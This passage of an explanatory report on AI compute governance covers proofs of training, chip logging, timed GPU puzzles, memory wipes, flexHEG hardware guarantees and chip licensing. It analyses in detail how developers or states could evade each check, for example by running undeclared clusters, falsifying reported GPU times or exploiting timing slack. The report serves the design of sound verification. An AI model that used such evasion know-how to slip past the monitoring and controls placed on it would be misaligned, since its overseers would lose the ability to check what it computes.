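4. The developer reruns those steps and proves in zero knowledge that the chosen numbers are correct, follow the declared procedure and match the earlier hashes.

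The developer can also commit to a limit, such as 10^25 FLOP, and each proof then includes a running total. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, half of the steps would use data missing from the committed dataset, and seven random checks would catch this with 99% probability. The same checks would probably miss a single altered step.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. They cite an earlier estimate that put the overhead of proving training in zero knowledge at about 500,000 times. For a $100 million run, the proofs would cost about $326,000. Most of the added expense comes from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, so that a rerun matches the original exactly. Requiring an exact match removes the tolerance that helps forgers of ordinary transcripts. Fixed-order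 addition slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. But a frontier run also splits individual calculations across GPUs, and the fixed-order settings now available for that are much slower.

The design still needs hardware that the developer does not control, because a developer that produces every hash can make up a consistent set for training that never happened. An independent device has to record the traffic between the servers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer a network tap that the auditor owns. As a stopgap, they would accept a programmable network card that attests to its own firmware, though that brings back the problem of keys inside hardware that the developer owns. Neither device can observe traffic between GPUs in the same server.

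The design covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, as well as reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres. These are large omissions, since DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the paper's examples of frontier models, are mixtures of experts.

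Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can add the missing types without a redesign. For reinforcement learning, they would start with tasks that a fixed rule can mark, such as writing code that must pass a test. Training on human ratings is likely to be harder. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method can cover every calculation that relies on outside answers, such as human judgement or web pages. Such a method becomes possible if the source signs each answer, so a developer might need its human raters to sign their ratings.

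The "possible" in the paper's title therefore refers to a blueprint with 13 open problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect it to take about three years to turn this blueprint into a deployable proof of concept. They say the riskiest problem is producing a zero-knowledge proof, in the GPU's own arithmetic, of the half of training that adjusts the weights. Nobody has yet done this for a language model with even a million parameters, and a fundamental obstacle would force them to rethink the whole protocol.

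### The run that nobody declared

Suppose someone solves all 13 problems. A developer with 10,000 H100s trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, and supplies a flawless proof. If the developer also secretly trains another model on a second cluster with three times as much compute, the proof for the first model remains valid.

The proof establishes that a certain procedure, applied to certain data and starting weights, gives a certain model. It does not cover what other GPUs were doing, and better mathematics cannot fix this. The developer could also copy the finished model and keep training the copy elsewhere, and the original proof would still pass. The network tap in the 2026 design would detect extra training on the cables it is attached to, but it would miss training on a cluster without a tap.

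Proofs constrain models that the verifier can access. A regulator could require a training proof for every model on sale, and companies could use inference proofs to show that customers' answers come from the declared model. Selling access to an undeclared model would then be difficult. These checks would not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research or that an army keeps for itself.

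Shavit's plan is designed to detect undeclared runs using records made by the chips. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip's work, hashes the part of the model in memory, and stores the hash where only the firmware can write. The developer then has to account for every hash that an inspector finds. An honest account of a hash from a forbidden run would reveal the run, and an unexplained hash would be grounds for suspicion.

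The inspectors also need to know about every chip, so Shavit proposes a directory that records each chip's owners from the factory onwards. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, each saving a snapshot every ten days on average. Shavit calculates that if inspectors checked about 770 chips a year, they would have a 90% chance of catching a run above twice the EU's threshold within a month of the run's end. If the developer had another 10,000 chips in an unlisted building, inspecting the listed ones would never uncover a run there.

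The logging has to be in firmware that the owner cannot replace. Shavit cites Nvidia's mining limiter as a precedent for this kind of enforcement, and warns that chips may need to reject older signed firmware that lacks the logging. Nvidia's leaked driver illustrates the risk, since it was also validly signed. An owner with unlimited physical access might still defeat these protections, so inspectors would also examine the chips for tampering.

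Even then, the plan has gaps. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Chips running climate models or other scientific work produce no training transcript, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell such jobs from training. Some chips would have to be exempt for now, so the guarantee would cover only those that the developer agreed to have monitored.

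An ordinary program on the host could do the logging on existing machines, taking the same snapshots and calculating the same hashes. But the developer's administrators could switch it off during an undeclared run, or give it weights from a permitted one. Every hash in the log would then match a genuine transcript, and an inspector who examined the GPU would find no record to compare with the log. The verifier could again check only the runs that the developer chose to disclose.

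With a reliable count of chips, the verifier could still put an upper limit on the developer's total computing, but even a perfect proof of the declared run can leave spare capacity within that limit. To rule out a hidden run without requiring new chips, the verifier would need to keep the spare capacity occupied, for example by filling the GPUs' memory with data it chooses.

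## Timed computing and memory challenges on untrusted GPUs

A GPU can perform only so many operations per second, hold only so much data, and move that data only so fast. A verifier who knows these limits can send questions that the GPU can answer on time only if it is doing little else. If an undeclared workload is using the chip, the answers arrive late. In the purest version, the verifier doesn't have to trust any key, driver or monitor in the machine.

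### Timing a program that checks itself

Software-based attestation used timing to find out which program a computer was running, without a key in the hardware. Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer*, built a version for an Intel Pentium 4 Xeon processor in 2005:

1. The verifier sends the computer a random number and starts a clock.
2. A program on the computer uses that number to calculate a checksum, a short value that depends on every instruction in the program.
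3. The verifier, which has its own copy of the program, checks the value and how long it took to arrive.

An altered program gives the wrong checksum unless it looks up the original instructions each time it needs them, which takes extra time. SWATT, an earlier system, worked similarly but checked the device's entire memory, which takes too long on a large machine.

Seshadri and colleagues had to assume that the verifier knew the exact processor and its speed, that nobody had overclocked it, and that no faster computer was helping it. They also had no proof that their checksum program was the fastest possible, and a faster one would give an attacker time to hide changes.

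The blog post *Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005) argued that VMware's existing software for running one operating system inside another already showed that Pioneer was vulnerable. *Conqueror*, by Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi, noted that researchers had found other ways to defeat Pioneer. *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (2009) presented two general attacks on similar methods for small devices, although other researchers contested some of the findings.

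Perito and Tsudik's *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* uses proofs of secure erasure, in which the verifier makes a device fill its memory with random data and prove that it has done so. This erases whatever program was there before, so the verifier doesn't need to identify it.

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) brought the self-checking program to GPUs. On an A100, the program took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the time limit was set at 0.4964 seconds. Adding one instruction that did nothing raised the time to at least 0.4966 seconds. This exceeded the limit by at least 0.2 milliseconds, so the verifier would have detected the change.

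That version lacked a defence against an attacker who runs an altered copy of the program from another part of memory. Adding the defence reduced the program to 75% of the GPU's peak speed, which leaves room for an attacker's extra instructions. Ivanov and colleagues think chipmakers, who know their hardware better, could close this gap.

SAGE also runs the verifier's software in a trusted execution environment on the same host, to keep network delays out of the measurement. It therefore depends on protected hardware inside the prover's server, and Ivanov and colleagues exclude physical attacks on that hardware.

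### Puzzles that a busy GPU solves slowly

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, consider the case where the verifier can trust neither the host nor the GPU. They try to detect whether a GPU is busy, without identifying the program it is running. Three of their four tests are puzzles that compete with other work for parts of the chip:

| Puzzle | What the GPU has to do | What it competes for | Tested on |
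|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try inputs until one has a hash below a set value | Memory and general-purpose cores | T4, a small older GPU |
| Sequential delay puzzle | Square a large number about a million times, each time starting from the last result | General-purpose cores | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply grids of 32,768 by 32,768 numbers until the result has a low enough hash | Tensor cores, the circuits that do most AI arithmetic | H100 |

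The verifier can check all three answers much faster than the GPU can find them. It checks the matrix puzzle with the same random-number shortcut that lets a zero-knowledge proof check a multiplication with little computation. When Monfared and colleagues ran language models on the same GPU, the answers took longer, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

Hash and matrix puzzles both involve luck, because the GPU may find a solution on its first try or its ten-thousandth. The solving time T follows an exponential distribution:

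P(T > t) = e^(−λt)

Here λ is the average number of solutions per second. The verifier has to add up many solving times before it can tell a slow GPU from chance variation.

Suppose an otherwise idle GPU solves one hash puzzle per second on average. Monfared and colleagues recommend using at least about 20 puzzles, which would take 20 seconds on average. To keep false alarms to 5%, the verifier would have to accept any total up to 27.9 seconds, plus an allowance for network delay. A prover who diverted 20% of the GPU to other work would average 25 seconds and fail the test only about 28% of the time. With 1,000 puzzles, the limit would be only 5% above the average and the verifier would almost certainly detect the diversion, but the GPU would spend about 17 minutes solving puzzles.

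The sequential puzzle's running time is much more predictable because the number of steps is fixed. Extra processors cannot speed up a single chain of squarings, since each step needs the previous result. But the puzzle mainly uses the general-purpose cores, so it is less suited to detecting work on the tensor cores.

All three puzzles also slow down permitted work. When Monfared and colleagues ran them alongside language models for ten minutes, all three raised power use, and the hash and sequential puzzles noticeably slowed the models. A verifier could reduce the burden by sending puzzles less often, but the prover could then use the GPU freely between them.

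### Sixty gigabytes of random data

The fourth test occupies the GPU's memory instead of its processors. Monfared and colleagues ran it on an H100, which typically has 80 GB of memory:

1. The prover stores 60 GB of random data in the GPU's memory. Random data cannot be compressed, so it takes up the full 60 GB.
2. The verifier waits for a random time of up to two minutes, then sends a fresh random number.
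3. The GPU uses that number to calculate a hash that depends on the stored data, reading it in an order that the prover could not have predicted.
4. The verifier checks the hash and the response time, then picks a new random wait.

A prover who needs space on the GPU could move the data to the server's main memory, but the GPU would then have to fetch it over the much slower PCIe connection. In 550 measurements, the difference in response time between data kept on the GPU and data held in main memory was more than 350 milliseconds.

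Monfared and colleagues then ran language models next to the stored random data. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, needs about 36 GB even when its 72 billion parameters are compressed to half a byte each. Only 20 GB was free, so part of the random data spilled into main memory, and the answers came back visibly later than with the smaller models.

The gap should be roughly the amount of data divided by the speed of the slower connection. Monfared and colleagues give this formula but no speeds, so the figures below use typical peak speeds for an H100:

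| Where the data is | Approximate speed | Time to read 60 GB |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own memory | 3,350 GB per second | 0.018 seconds |
| The server's main memory, over PCIe | 64 GB per second | 0.94 seconds |

Reading all 60 GB once should therefore produce a gap of about 0.92 seconds, over twice the 350-millisecond minimum that Monfared and colleagues give. The difference may arise because each challenge read only part of the data, since PCIe can move about 22 GB in 350 milliseconds. That would not be a flaw in itself, because the prover cannot tell in advance which part the GPU will need.

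A prover who moves only some of the data is harder to detect. If moving all 60 GB delays the answer by 350 milliseconds and the delay is proportional to the amount moved, moving 6 GB would delay it by only about 35 milliseconds. The verifier would have to tell that delay apart from ordinary variation in network delay.

### Whose clock, and whose GPU?

The verifier times the puzzles on its own clock, from sending the challenge to receiving the answer. In the memory test, Monfared and colleagues also record how long the calculation took on the GPU, and use the difference between the total time and the GPU time as a sign of where the data was. The prover's server reports the GPU time, so the prover can falsify it.

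The verifier should therefore time responses with its own clock, so its measurements include the network delay. A gap of 350 milliseconds is longer than most round trips on the internet, so a verifier could detect it from another country. But the verifier has to allow for some delay, and the prover can use any excess. If the verifier allows 100 milliseconds for a connection that takes 10, the prover has 90 milliseconds left, enough to fetch almost 6 GB of data over PCIe.

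Monfared and colleagues do not set a threshold for the memory test or report false-alarm or miss rates. With an average wait of one minute between challenges to each GPU, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would receive about 14.4 million challenges a day. Even 550 measurements without a mistake would be compatible with an error rate of about 0.5%, which could mean over 70,000 false alarms a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the verifier would need to know it before accusing anyone. The verifier could also ignore isolated late answers and look for repeated ones, as long as this did not give the prover too many attempts without consequence.

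The verifier also needs to know which GPU answered. Monfared and colleagues suggest using small differences in how GPUs round numbers as a fingerprint. These differences identify the GPU model but not the individual device, so an undeclared H100 could answer for a declared one. The researchers consider this limitation acceptable.

Such a swap would not free any memory overall if each declared GPU has its own 60 GB of random data, because an undeclared GPU would have to hold the data for each declared GPU that stops holding it. The bigger problem is that a prover with undeclared GPUs can train on them directly, so the verifier again needs a reliable count of chips.

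Even without undeclared GPUs, the test leaves 20 GB free on each H100, or 200 TB across 10,000 of them. Training a model with a trillion parameters commonly requires about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 TB, for the weights and the other values that training updates. The prover also needs space for intermediate results, and having only 20 GB per GPU would slow the run. But to stop even the 16 TB from fitting, the verifier would have to leave less than 1.6 GB free on each GPU.

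The random data would displace a permitted model, such as a hospital's 70-billion-parameter assistant, just as it would an undeclared one, and the resulting delays would look similar to the verifier. The test is therefore better suited to GPUs that are supposed to be nearly idle than to GPUs serving users.

Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators and do not claim to prove correct execution. The memory test meets that modest standard, since it showed that a very large model could not share an H100 with 60 GB of random data without a visible delay. It is much less convincing as a way to detect a prover who splits an undeclared run into pieces that fit in the remaining memory.

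### Wiping the memory between jobs

A verifier could avoid competing with permitted work by filling the memory only occasionally. Training has to preserve a model's changing weights from one step to the next, so wiping every place where they could be stored would erase an undeclared run's progress. After the wipe, the prover could reload only approved models and software.

The memory challenge uses the proof of secure erasure that Perito and Tsudik proposed for small devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* notes that researchers had never compared the proposed methods in the same experimental setting. A data centre is much harder to wipe than a small device, since a single rack can hold hundreds of terabytes.

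samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes a version that the engineering company Amodo Design tested on Nvidia H200s. Sending 500 TB of random data to a rack would take two to three hours over a typical 400-gigabit connection, so the company instead sends a short starting value from which the machine calculates the data. Each piece is a hash of earlier pieces, so the prover cannot recreate a missing one without recalculating many others.

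The verifier then asks for pieces from random places and allows too little time to recalculate them. In Amodo's design, the deadline is 1 millisecond. A server's main processor can calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, while recreating a missing piece takes at least 65,536. The guarantee would therefore fail if the prover had hardware that calculated these hashes just 1.6 times as fast. The verifier again has to know what equipment the prover has, and it must isolate the network so that outside machines cannot help.

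The company estimates that wiping one compute tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, excluding its disks, would take about 43 minutes. Wiping every tray at the same time once a day would take up about 3% of the cluster's working time. The trays have to be wiped together because the prover could otherwise move data from a tray about to be wiped to one already wiped.

Disks are much slower. Amodo's test drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second but averaged about 160 when writing a full terabyte. At that rate, wiping a GB200 tray with 15 TB of storage could take more than 24 hours. Amodo wants to try writing to several disks in parallel, and is considering data centres that keep storage separate from the computing trays.

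The wipe always leaves a small part of the memory untouched, because the software that performs it must stay in memory. Amodo aims to get this part below 1 GB. That is too small for a large model's training state, but a thousand trays could together hold 1 TB, and a prover might compress the data it wants to keep.

A wipe also does not erase data stored off-site. If the prover can copy an undeclared model's weights to an outside disk beforehand and load them again afterwards, it loses only the time the copying takes. Amodo therefore intends wipes to be used alongside network taps and recomputation.

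### Proving that a GPU is doing nothing

In December 2025, a researcher sketched the requirements for memory-exhaustion protocols, which would give a stronger guarantee. Suppose a treaty lets each side run an approved model for its users but forbids training. Over an agreed period, the verifier sends random data and questions to the prover's GPU, then reports whether it found a violation. The protocol should expose a prover who did any substantial computing other than the approved work.

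The simplest case is a GPU that should be idle. The verifier fills its memory with random data and later asks for all of it back. In between, the prover has almost no free memory for other work. It could still use the occupied memory by temporarily changing the data and then restoring it, a technique called catalytic computation, but this is probably of little practical use.

The verifier can repeatedly ask for the result of a short calculation that uses all the data stored in memory, which is faster than transferring the full contents each time. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read 80 GB, so a new question every 24 milliseconds would keep the memory almost constantly busy. Answering would leave the prover little time for anything else, and a prover who had deleted much of the data could not answer in time.

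A real server also has disks and a CPU. The prover might store the data on a disk and retrieve it for each question, but the time limit can probably prevent this. The prover might also have the CPU compute the answers while the GPU does other work. Preventing that would require questions based on a calculation that GPUs do far faster than CPUs, such as multiplying large matrices. The researcher had not checked whether this works with a real H100's specifications, and described the protocol as brittle.

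Allowing the GPU to run an approved model makes the problem much harder, because the model needs the memory that the random data would fill. The verifier also cannot assume that the prover stores the model in the expected way. The prover might free memory for something else by compressing the model, or by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later.

The proposed solution is to scramble the memory's contents so that they look random to the prover, who then cannot compress them. The prover would run the approved model with a program that works on the scrambled data but hides how to unscramble it, a technique called program obfuscation. The strongest form of obfuscation is impossible in general, and the weaker form that might be enough would slow the computation enormously. The researcher had only a sketch of why the scheme would be secure, and called that a conjecture.

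Filling the GPU's spare arithmetic capacity instead of its memory has a similar problem. A GPU that generates text for users typically uses less than half of this capacity, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The verifier could fill the rest with puzzles, but leaving only 1% of the capacity unaccounted for would probably slow the permitted work a great deal.

### Switching GPUs off, or sharing a data centre

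The same researcher doubted that memory-exhaustion protocols are needed. If a treaty requires GPUs to be idle, the parties can switch them off or destroy them, and inspectors can check that a large data centre is drawing little electricity and needs little cooling. This is cheaper than keeping every GPU busy with random data, and it doesn't require anyone to know the fastest way to answer a challenge.

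If both sides want to keep using some GPUs, they could put them in a shared data centre. The researcher gave the example of a site in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would set up each GPU together to run an approved model. Each side would see which software was installed, so neither would need to infer it from timings.

A shared site has practical problems. Each country would have to send valuable chips abroad and rely on a connection that someone could cut in a crisis. Both would want guards there to stop the other from changing the software after the technicians leave, and both would worry about the other reading their users' requests. The arrangement also covers only the GPUs at the site, so each side would still need to account for the rest.

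Those problems are at least familiar to diplomats and security staff. Timed challenges make the most sense when a verifier cannot send anyone into the building, but that is also when the verifier has the most trouble finding out how many GPUs the prover has, how fast they are, and whether another machine is helping them answer.

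## Chips built to be verified, and whether rivals can trust the same chip

With timed challenges, the verifier has to infer from outside what a GPU is doing. A chipmaker could instead build a monitor into the hardware that reads the chip's activity directly and signs its measurements before the prover's host handles them. The prover would then gain nothing by rewriting a driver and would have to attack the hardware, which takes special equipment and may mean repeating the work on every chip. But the verifier would also have to trust whoever made the monitor.

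### A second processor in a sealed case

The most detailed proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a design with four parts:

- A guarantee processor, separate from the AI chip, sits between that chip and everything else. It observes the data and instructions going in and out, and signs statements about them. Its design is public, so outsiders can check it.
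- A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors and contains sensors that detect attempts to open it.
- A tamper response erases the secret keys if the sensors detect a break-in. It can also destroy the AI chip.
- An update system changes the rules that the guarantee processor checks, but only if enough of the agreed parties sign the change. A treaty might require signatures from three out of five governments, for example.

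The owner could use the guarantee processor only to prove what the chip has done, or the parties could also configure it to block forbidden work.

Counting the compute behind a model is harder than reading one chip's counter, because thousands of chips pass results back and forth. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If A added B's running total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would count its own work twice and get 5,000. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) avoids this by attaching a list of each chip's contribution to every message. A then records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which makes 3,000.

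A developer might also split a long training run into several shorter ones and pass the partly trained model from one to the next as if it were ordinary data. The guarantee processor could counter this by refusing large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had approved it or it was at least three months old. If each run could use at most 10^26 FLOP, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27 FLOP this way.

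FlexHEG could also support the claim that the prover ran no undeclared workloads. If the recorded jobs account for all the computation the chips could have done, the chips had no capacity left for anything else. This works only for chips that have a guarantee processor, and only for rules about the computation itself. For example, Petrie and colleagues note that a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them.

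### From new firmware to new silicon

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these features to AI hardware:

| Change | What it resists | Main weakness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the host, backed by existing attestation | Falsified records of which program ran | Physical attacks, and the owner can run different software | Short |
| New firmware on existing chips | Altered software and unsigned firmware | Physical attacks | About a year for a simple version |
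| Added parts, such as a new network card in a sealed case | Software attacks and some physical tampering | Easier to disconnect from the AI chip | 2 to 4 years if the parts fit easily |
| A guarantee processor built into the AI chip or its circuit board | Most attacks without a specialist laboratory | Needs the chipmaker's help and cannot be added later | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

The last estimate adds one to four years for changing the leading chip designs to 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If the chipmakers began in December 2026, the transition would finish between August 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

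For a faster version, they favour replacing the network card, which carries data between servers. Amazon already uses its own cards as a security barrier. Encrypting the traffic that leaves a server would take computing equal to about 0.5% of an H100's capacity, compared with 3% for the direct links between GPUs and 11% for the GPU's memory. But data on the direct links, which carry about seven times as much, doesn't pass through the card. The card could read the GPUs' memory to find out more, though Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled attacker might falsify what it reads.

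The enclosure is at least as hard to build as the processor. A tamper-evident enclosure only has to show an inspector that someone opened it, but a tamper-responsive one has to detect the break-in and erase the keys before the attacker reaches them. It also needs a battery, so that unplugging the server does not switch off the sensors.

An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the sealed case without leaving a gap for an attacker's tools. Chips also break down. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected stops. If the chips were in sealed cases, technicians would have to open the cases or discard working parts along with broken ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips inside each case, so the rest can keep running after a few fail.

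Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model. They think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per chip. That cost matters because a spy may need to open only one enclosure to steal a model, while a developer hiding a large training run would have to open thousands.

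### A chip that needs a licence

Offline licensing is a simpler way for hardware to enforce a rule. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that would need only new firmware on chips with common security features, which the H100 appears to have. A licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that lets one particular chip run for a set number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace its work). It operates as follows:

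1. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence with the chip's own ID, a valid signature and a higher serial number than any licence used before.
2. The firmware permanently records the serial number, so that the owner cannot use the licence twice.
3. The chip works normally while the firmware counts down the cycles.
4. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops until the owner supplies another licence.

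Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last almost a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can request a licence by email and load it by hand.

A licensed chip stops by default, whatever it is computing, unlike a card with Nvidia's mining limiter. Restarting it requires a signature made with a key that the regulator never gives to the owner, so the owner could not restart it by rewriting the driver. Petrie expects the firmware to be easier to write than the mining limiter, since it does not have to tell different kinds of work apart. He estimates three months for a first working version and six for a more robust one.

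The chip would still accept firmware that its maker signed by mistake, as Nvidia's cards accepted the leaked driver. Petrie's design includes a counter that never goes down and makes the chip reject older firmware, but the counter goes up only when the owner installs an update.

The chip may also have little spare permanent memory, perhaps tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence used up one of 100 bits and the chip lasted five years, a licence would have to cover about 18 days. A regulator that wanted to stop the chip might have to wait that long.

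A licence controls who can use a chip, but the owner of a licensed chip can still train any model. Licensing suits export controls, because a smuggled chip would stop working unless someone lied to the regulator to get new licences. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that governments confident in such controls might let companies sell chips to more countries. But buyers may see the licence as a kill switch, since the chip stops working without a foreign government's permission.

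A later design, proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), makes the licence check harder to remove by scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks the licence and can stop an essential operation. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would add 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once each block has defences against electrical interference and against attackers who measure its power use to extract information.

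### What is ready, and the chips already sold

Ansari's 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some appear at more than one level because they have simple and advanced versions. These are examples from each level:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, site inspections, export controls |
| Near term | Location checks by ping, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
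| Needs research | FLOP counting on the chip, flexHEG, off-switches, proofs of training |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments sign, built-in limits on data exchange between chips |

The mechanisms in the first row don't need a new chip. Those Ansari considers most useful for a treaty are mostly in the third row, with site inspections the main exception. Nobody had built flexHEG or the embedded off-switches and tested them against physical attacks. The ratings are Ansari's reading of published work, so a secret government project could be further along.

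Ansari also warns that governments may have limited time to demand new chip features, because they can do so only while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this leverage could fade between about 2032 and 2036. Development would take 18 months to four years, and the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. If work began in December 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, when the leverage may already have faded.

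Millions of chips without these features are already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will keep running for years with few or no guarantees, even if manufacturers add flexHEG to new ones.

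Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a census of existing chips, followed by a recall to add flexHEG features to some of them. They admit that a government could make its companies falsify their records, but they argue that the rules only need to cover the most powerful models, which will require more and more computing. Nvidia's total installed computing power has been growing by a factor of about 2.3 each year. At that rate, today's chips would make up less than 4% of the total in four years.

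This argument works for a compute threshold that rises with the frontier but not for a fixed one, because 10,000 old H100s will still be able to exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a month. A cluster of that size would also be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s draw.

### China asks Nvidia about backdoors

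Even a perfect seal would not reassure a government that suspects the manufacturer. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way for someone else to access or control a chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down.

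Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that Nvidia's GPUs had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them.

The Chinese regulator did not publish technical evidence with its accusation, and China had a commercial reason to raise doubts because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But Nvidia had no practical way to prove its denial. FlexHEG would make such disputes harder to settle, because its guarantee processor is meant to monitor the chip and may be able to disable it. China would have to be convinced that the processor did both only under the agreed rules, and the United States would need the same assurance about a Chinese processor.

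### Why inspection cannot settle it

Engineers can inspect a chip by removing its layers one at a time and photographing each one. This destroys the chip, so they can't be certain that others from the same factory have the same circuitry. They also need the original design to compare with the photographs, and chipmakers treat their designs as trade secrets. Even with the design, engineers would have to compare the 80 billion transistors in an H100 and understand what any difference does.

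Testing how the chip behaves is no more conclusive. A hidden circuit could stay inactive until it receives one particular 128-bit number. At a billion guesses per second, trying every possible number would take about 10^22 years.

The weakness may also be in the design itself, in which case even an honest factory would copy it into every chip. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Experts could read every step of both public standards and still disagree about whether a particular choice was innocent. Aarne and Petrie expect hidden weaknesses in physical defences to be even harder to find, because the science of designing those defences is less mature.

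### What warhead inspectors tried

Nuclear inspectors have the longest experience of measuring something secret with an instrument that two sides have to trust. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on the Trilateral Initiative to let the IAEA verify plutonium from dismantled weapons while its form was still secret. An ordinary radiation detector would have shown inspectors too much about the weapons' design.

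Their solution was an information barrier, a closed system that contains the detector's electronics and compares the measurements with agreed limits. It might check whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and whether there is at least a minimum amount. The inspector sees only a yes or no, such as a green or red light.

The inspector has to know that the instrument's green light reflects a real measurement and not a hidden switch, while the host, the country that owns the weapon, has to know that the instrument does not store or transmit secrets. It is hard to satisfy both, because the inspector would like to bring the instrument and take it home afterwards to examine it, but the host would like to supply it and keep it, since its memory might contain secret data after a measurement. The Trilateral Initiative produced prototypes and a draft legal agreement, but neither the United States nor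 Russia ever submitted plutonium for inspection under it.

The United Kingdom and Norway began working on the same problem in 2007. Their specialists designed an information barrier together, so that neither side had to accept a design it did not understand. Joint design does not prove that the unit in the room matches the agreed drawings. One remedy is to build several identical units and let the inspector choose some at random to take apart before the host uses another. The British and Norwegians had the advantage of being allies with no treaty violation to hide from each other.

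*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype warhead inspection device built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The chip has only a few thousand transistors, so experts can examine all of them. Its designers also had no reason to expect that it would be used to inspect warheads, so a backdoor for that purpose is very unlikely.

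An old processor such as the 6502 can handle a radiation measurement because the task is small and slow, but the network card in a flexHEG design might have to handle 100 billion bytes per second. The 6502 runs at about a million cycles per second, so 100,000 bytes would arrive on every cycle. Petrie and Aarne would also like the guarantee processor to recheck some of the AI chip's calculations, which would ideally take about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU. Even that would require a modern chip that nobody can examine by eye.

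### Joint designs, duplicate processors and sampling

Aarne and Petrie's first answer to the problem of trust is to publish the design and have experts from rival countries question every choice in it, or to design the parts together from the start. Open designs have some commercial support. Shavit notes that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use Caliptra, an open design for a chip's root of trust. An open design makes a deliberate weakness harder to hide, but Aarne and Petrie recognise that joint work also lets a state propose a weakness, for example an enclosure that only its own laboratories know how to open.

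If two blocs cannot agree on one processor, each could make its own. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor could not be used to secretly approve forbidden work, because the outputs would differ. In an example from Aarne and Petrie, using two processors raises the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price. But either bloc could shut down its rival's data centres by making its own processor give wrong answers. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

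They would also put representatives of each bloc in the factories, and send chips at random to different testing sites and customers. Inspectors would then take about one finished device in 1,000 for extensive testing, including detailed imaging of at least some of the chips. If someone has altered n devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

P = 1 − 0.999^n

| Altered devices | Chance that the sample includes one |
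|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

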